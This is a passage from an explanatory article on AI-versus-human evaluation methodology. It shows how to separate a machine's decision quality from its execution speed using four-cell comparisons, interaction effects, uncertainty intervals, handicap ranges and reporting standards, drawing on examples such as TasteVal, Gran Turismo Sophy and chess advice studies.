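These points don't belong to decisions or execution alone, but some methods assign them to one or the other. Economists often explain gaps between groups with the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which changes one factor at a time. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) shows that the original version gives the whole interaction to a single factor. In the example, an evaluator who replaces the person's decisions first attributes 8 points to decisions and 27 to execution. Replacing execution first gives 23 points to decisions and 12 to execution.

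Averaging over the two orders gives 15.5 points for decisions and 19.5 for execution, which add up to the full 35. This average is called the Shapley value. *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data* (2026) uses it in medical statistics, where the effect of one change likewise depends on which other changes are already in place.

The range of 8 to 23 is more informative than the average of 15.5. People would gain 8 from the machine's choices if they still had to carry them out themselves, and 23 if a machine carried them out. The average describes no actual player, because nobody plays with execution halfway between a person's and a machine's. Effects of 15 and 16, or of −10 and 41, would also average 15.5 but would support very different conclusions.

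Effects with opposite signs occur in real data. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) studied intensive-care patients with moderately raised heart rates. The in-hospital death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. They estimated that the patients' condition on admission accounted for 2.1 points of this gap with women as the reference group and −0.7 with men, although the negative figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An average of 0.7 would hide the disagreement, so they recommend always reporting both directions.

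An evaluator should expect a large interaction when a machine uses tactics that only a fast player can carry out. A StarCraft program might start fights that it wins only by pulling each damaged unit out in time. A person who copied its decisions would lose many of those fights, which keeps the 58 low, and a person with machine execution might never think of starting them, which keeps the 62 low.

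The result therefore depends on whether the machine was trained to make choices for a person to carry out. If it was, it might pick safer tactics and score 64 instead of 58, and its decisions would then add 14 points. Choices suited to a steadier hand can even lower a person's score, as in the earlier aiming example.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. If the machine had scored 72 instead of 85, the interaction would be 2 points. But the machine's decisions would raise the score by 16% with either kind of execution, so there would be no interaction in percentages. Evaluators should choose the scale before they see the results.

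### A real comparison with machine execution

*TasteVal* fills in the machine-execution column for AI research by having experts and models design experiments for the same AI coder (Claude Opus 4.8). Its main measure is the computing time each side needs to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its final results were only about 1.14 times as good as the experts', measured from a deliberately weak starting solution. Its decisions can therefore look more than twice as good as the experts' if the evaluator counts computing time, but only slightly better if the evaluator counts final results.

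The experts never wrote their own code, so the interaction remains unknown. The researchers checked whether dividing the work reduced a model's performance. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when it designed experiments for the coder and 0.80 when a single agent did everything. The ratio of the two was 1.05, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67, so dividing the work had no clear effect, though a fairly large one is possible.

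The division may have affected people more. Experts and models could both ask an assistant about the coder's progress. Every expert did so, with a median of 28 questions per run. The models asked questions in 69% of their runs, with a median of 4 in those runs. The experts may have missed being able to look at the code themselves.

### Approximating the missing scores

Evaluators often can't hand a person's decisions to a machine, or a machine's to a person, without changing the task. They can approximate these combinations in three ways, each with its own biases.

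*Advice to a human player* is a proxy for machine decisions with human execution. But a strong chess engine recommends moves assuming that equally strong moves will follow. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) trained a model on human games to find the move that works best when a player of a given rating continues the game. In simulated games with a single recommendation, the model's moves beat the engine's by about 2 percentage points for weak players and 0.3 for strong ones.

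Narayanan and colleagues then had 20 people play 600 games from positions in which they expected the two kinds of advice to differ by at least 20 points. The advice designed for people did more than 35 points better than the engine's among the weakest players, but the kind of advice made no difference among the strongest. The weakest players fell short in their later decisions, not in hand speed, but advice that requires very fast hands would fail in the same way. An evaluator who relays a machine's usual choices to a person may therefore underestimate how well the machine could choose for that person.

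Advice also takes time to read, which lowers scores in a fast game, and players can ignore it. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, gave people advice from the AI agent CICERO during *Diplomacy*, a board game about negotiation. Novices became more competitive with experienced players, and just reading the advice could help even when players didn't follow it. An advised player's score therefore mixes the machine's decisions with improved human ones. What players learn from the advice may also raise their scores if they later play without it.

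*Software that carries out human commands* replaces some human decisions with machine execution. In the naval game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), people allocate resources once a minute, while software moves the aircraft and picks targets. Picking a target is a decision, so good software can make the person's judgment look better than it is. Their judgment looks worse than it is if the software has no command for what they want, or if they have had little practice with it.

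*TasteVal* limits the first bias by forbidding its coder to fill in important gaps or suggest what to try next. A monitor also rejects vague instructions before the coder sees them. The experts whose results formed the baseline had 5.6 instructions rejected per run, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, and about three quarters of the rejected instructions from humans lacked necessary detail. Rejections used none of the computing budget, so they may not have hurt the experts' results much.

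*A handicapped machine*, whose execution is limited, is another substitute for having a human carry out a machine's decisions. If the limits are too loose, as AlphaStar's were in its first matches, some of the machine's speed is counted as judgment, while limits that are too strict lead to an underestimate of its judgment.

### How uncertain the result is

Subtracting one score from another combines their errors. If each of the four scores has a standard error of 3 points and comes from separate trials, the difference between two scores has a standard error of √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points. The interaction, which uses all four scores, has a standard error of √(4 × 3²) = 6 points.

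| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions, with human execution | 8 | −0.3 to 16.3 |
| Decisions, with machine execution | 23 | 14.7 to 31.3 |
| Interaction | 15 | 3.2 to 26.8 |
| Decisions, averaged over both orders | 15.5 | 9.6 to 21.4 |

The average has the narrowest interval because it draws on all four scores. An evaluator who reported only the average would seem to have firm evidence of better decisions, even though these data don't rule out that the machine's decisions add nothing when humans carry them out. Having the same people play with and without machine execution would reduce the error in that comparison, because differences in their general ability would largely cancel out.

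Small samples widen the intervals quickly. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% margin of error for their average is about 4 points with 30 people, 7 with 10 and 25 with 3. Some published baselines are that small. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) notes that the human baseline for a test about climate science came from three non-experts.

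A published interval may also leave out the variation between people. *TasteVal* calculated its interval by resampling the tasks and the models' runs, but kept the experts' results on each task fixed. It had 24 experts for eight tasks, an average of only three per task, and another three might have set a noticeably different standard. The uncertainty about how Opus 5.5 compares with such experts is therefore wider than the published 1.15 to 4.37.

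One person's results also vary from attempt to attempt. *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a racing agent whose lap times had a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds over ten laps, compared with 480 milliseconds for a driver from the top 1% of players. If both had the same average and their times followed a bell curve, the driver's best of ten laps would typically be about 0.7 seconds faster than the agent's. Comparing best laps would then favour the driver, even though the two were equally fast on average.

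People improve with practice, and sometimes by watching the machine. In July 2021, the champion Valerio Gallo lapped one track in 114.466 seconds, 0.217 seconds slower than Gran Turismo Sophy's 114.249. Wurman and colleagues report that after seeing the lines the agent took, Gallo improved to 114.181 seconds, beating the agent's contest time by 0.068. Part of the original gap may have come from choices that a person could copy, although Gallo may also have gained from ordinary practice. Giving people time to practise before the test would reduce such effects.

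### A range of plausible handicaps

Errors in measuring human speed also carry over into the result. For racing drivers, *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) cites reaction times of 600 to 700 milliseconds in ordinary driving. In a simple button test, elite drivers took about 330 milliseconds and other people about 370, and anecdotal evidence suggests that some drivers need only 200. The driving figures probably include time spent deciding what to do, so they are too long to use as a handicap, but the remaining range of 200 to 330 milliseconds is wide.

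Suppose the evaluator in the two-by-two example got the 58 from a machine with a 250-millisecond delay, then retrains the machine for each of two other delays. The other three scores stay the same.

| Delay | Machine's score | Points added by its decisions, with human-like execution | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 66 | 16 | 7 |
| 250 ms | 58 | 8 | 15 |
| 330 ms | 47 | −3 | 26 |

With a delay of 200 milliseconds, the machine seems to make clearly better decisions than people even at human speed. At 330 milliseconds, its decisions seem slightly worse than people's, and its whole advantage depends on fast execution. An evaluator who can't say which delay is right should report that the effect of decisions is between −3 and 16 points with human-like execution.

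Measuring the players' own delay would narrow the range. Suppose the measurement gives 250 milliseconds with a standard error of 30. The machine loses roughly 0.15 points per millisecond in this range, so uncertainty about the delay adds a standard error of about 4.5 points. Combining this with the sampling error of 4.2 points gives a total standard error of √(4.2² + 4.5²) ≈ 6.2 points, and a 95% interval of about −4 to 20 for the 8-point effect. Having the same players play more games would reduce only the sampling error.

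### What to report

The standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, but its items on human baselines suit other tests as well. An evaluator who follows them would report:

- *Participants:* their number and qualifications, how the evaluator recruited them, and any likely bias, for instance if they all came from one research group.
- *Scores:* human results with a measure of uncertainty, and the reason for using an average or a best attempt.
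- *Differences in test conditions:* whether people answered fewer questions, used another interface or faced different scoring.
- *Time:* how long people had and how long they actually took.
- *Resources and motivation:* the tools people could use, their pay and bonuses, and any signs of low effort or technical trouble.
- *What would have changed the conclusion:* ideally written down and shared with an outside party before the test.

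ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government, adds the purpose of the evaluation and the setting it should inform. For a baseline that separates decisions from execution, readers also need to know:

- which of the four scores the evaluator measured, and how they approximated the others;
- every limit on the machine, the human data behind it, and whether the machine retrained under it;
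- the effect of decisions with each kind of execution, and the interaction, for each plausible handicap.

Differences in test conditions are easy to miss. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked three companies' reports against the standard. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no expert scores for its chemical and biological tests, so Reed and colleagues added published ones. The model was ahead on three tests and roughly level on the other three. But on a virology test, the experts had to select every correct answer to each question, while the model had to pick only one.

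That difference can change a score by many points. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% when it had to pick one answer and 44% when it had to find all the correct ones, although the two versions also had slightly different questions. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three reports specified concrete results that would have changed its conclusions.

### Three claims reworded

The evidence supports this wording: "With delays of up to 250 milliseconds, retrained versions of Gran Turismo Sophy set faster laps on one empty track than any human driver on record. They still had exact data about the car and more precise control." It does not support the claim that "even with human reactions, Gran Turismo Sophy is a better driver than any person," because the test involved no opponents.

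The study of lymph node slides supports the claim that the best of 32 algorithms identified slides with tumour more accurately than 11 pathologists who had about two hours for 129 slides, and about as well as one pathologist with no time limit. It does not support the broader claim that AI detects the spread of breast cancer better than pathologists.

For *TasteVal*, an accurate version of "AI now has better research judgment than human experts" would be: "On a set of machine-learning tasks with clear scoring, Claude Opus 5.5 needed an estimated 43% of the computing time that the best of a few experts needed to reach the same result. The same AI wrote the code for both sides." The 43% is 1 / 2.30, with a confidence interval from 23% to 87%. This version covers only designing experiments and interpreting their results, because the researchers had already chosen the problems.
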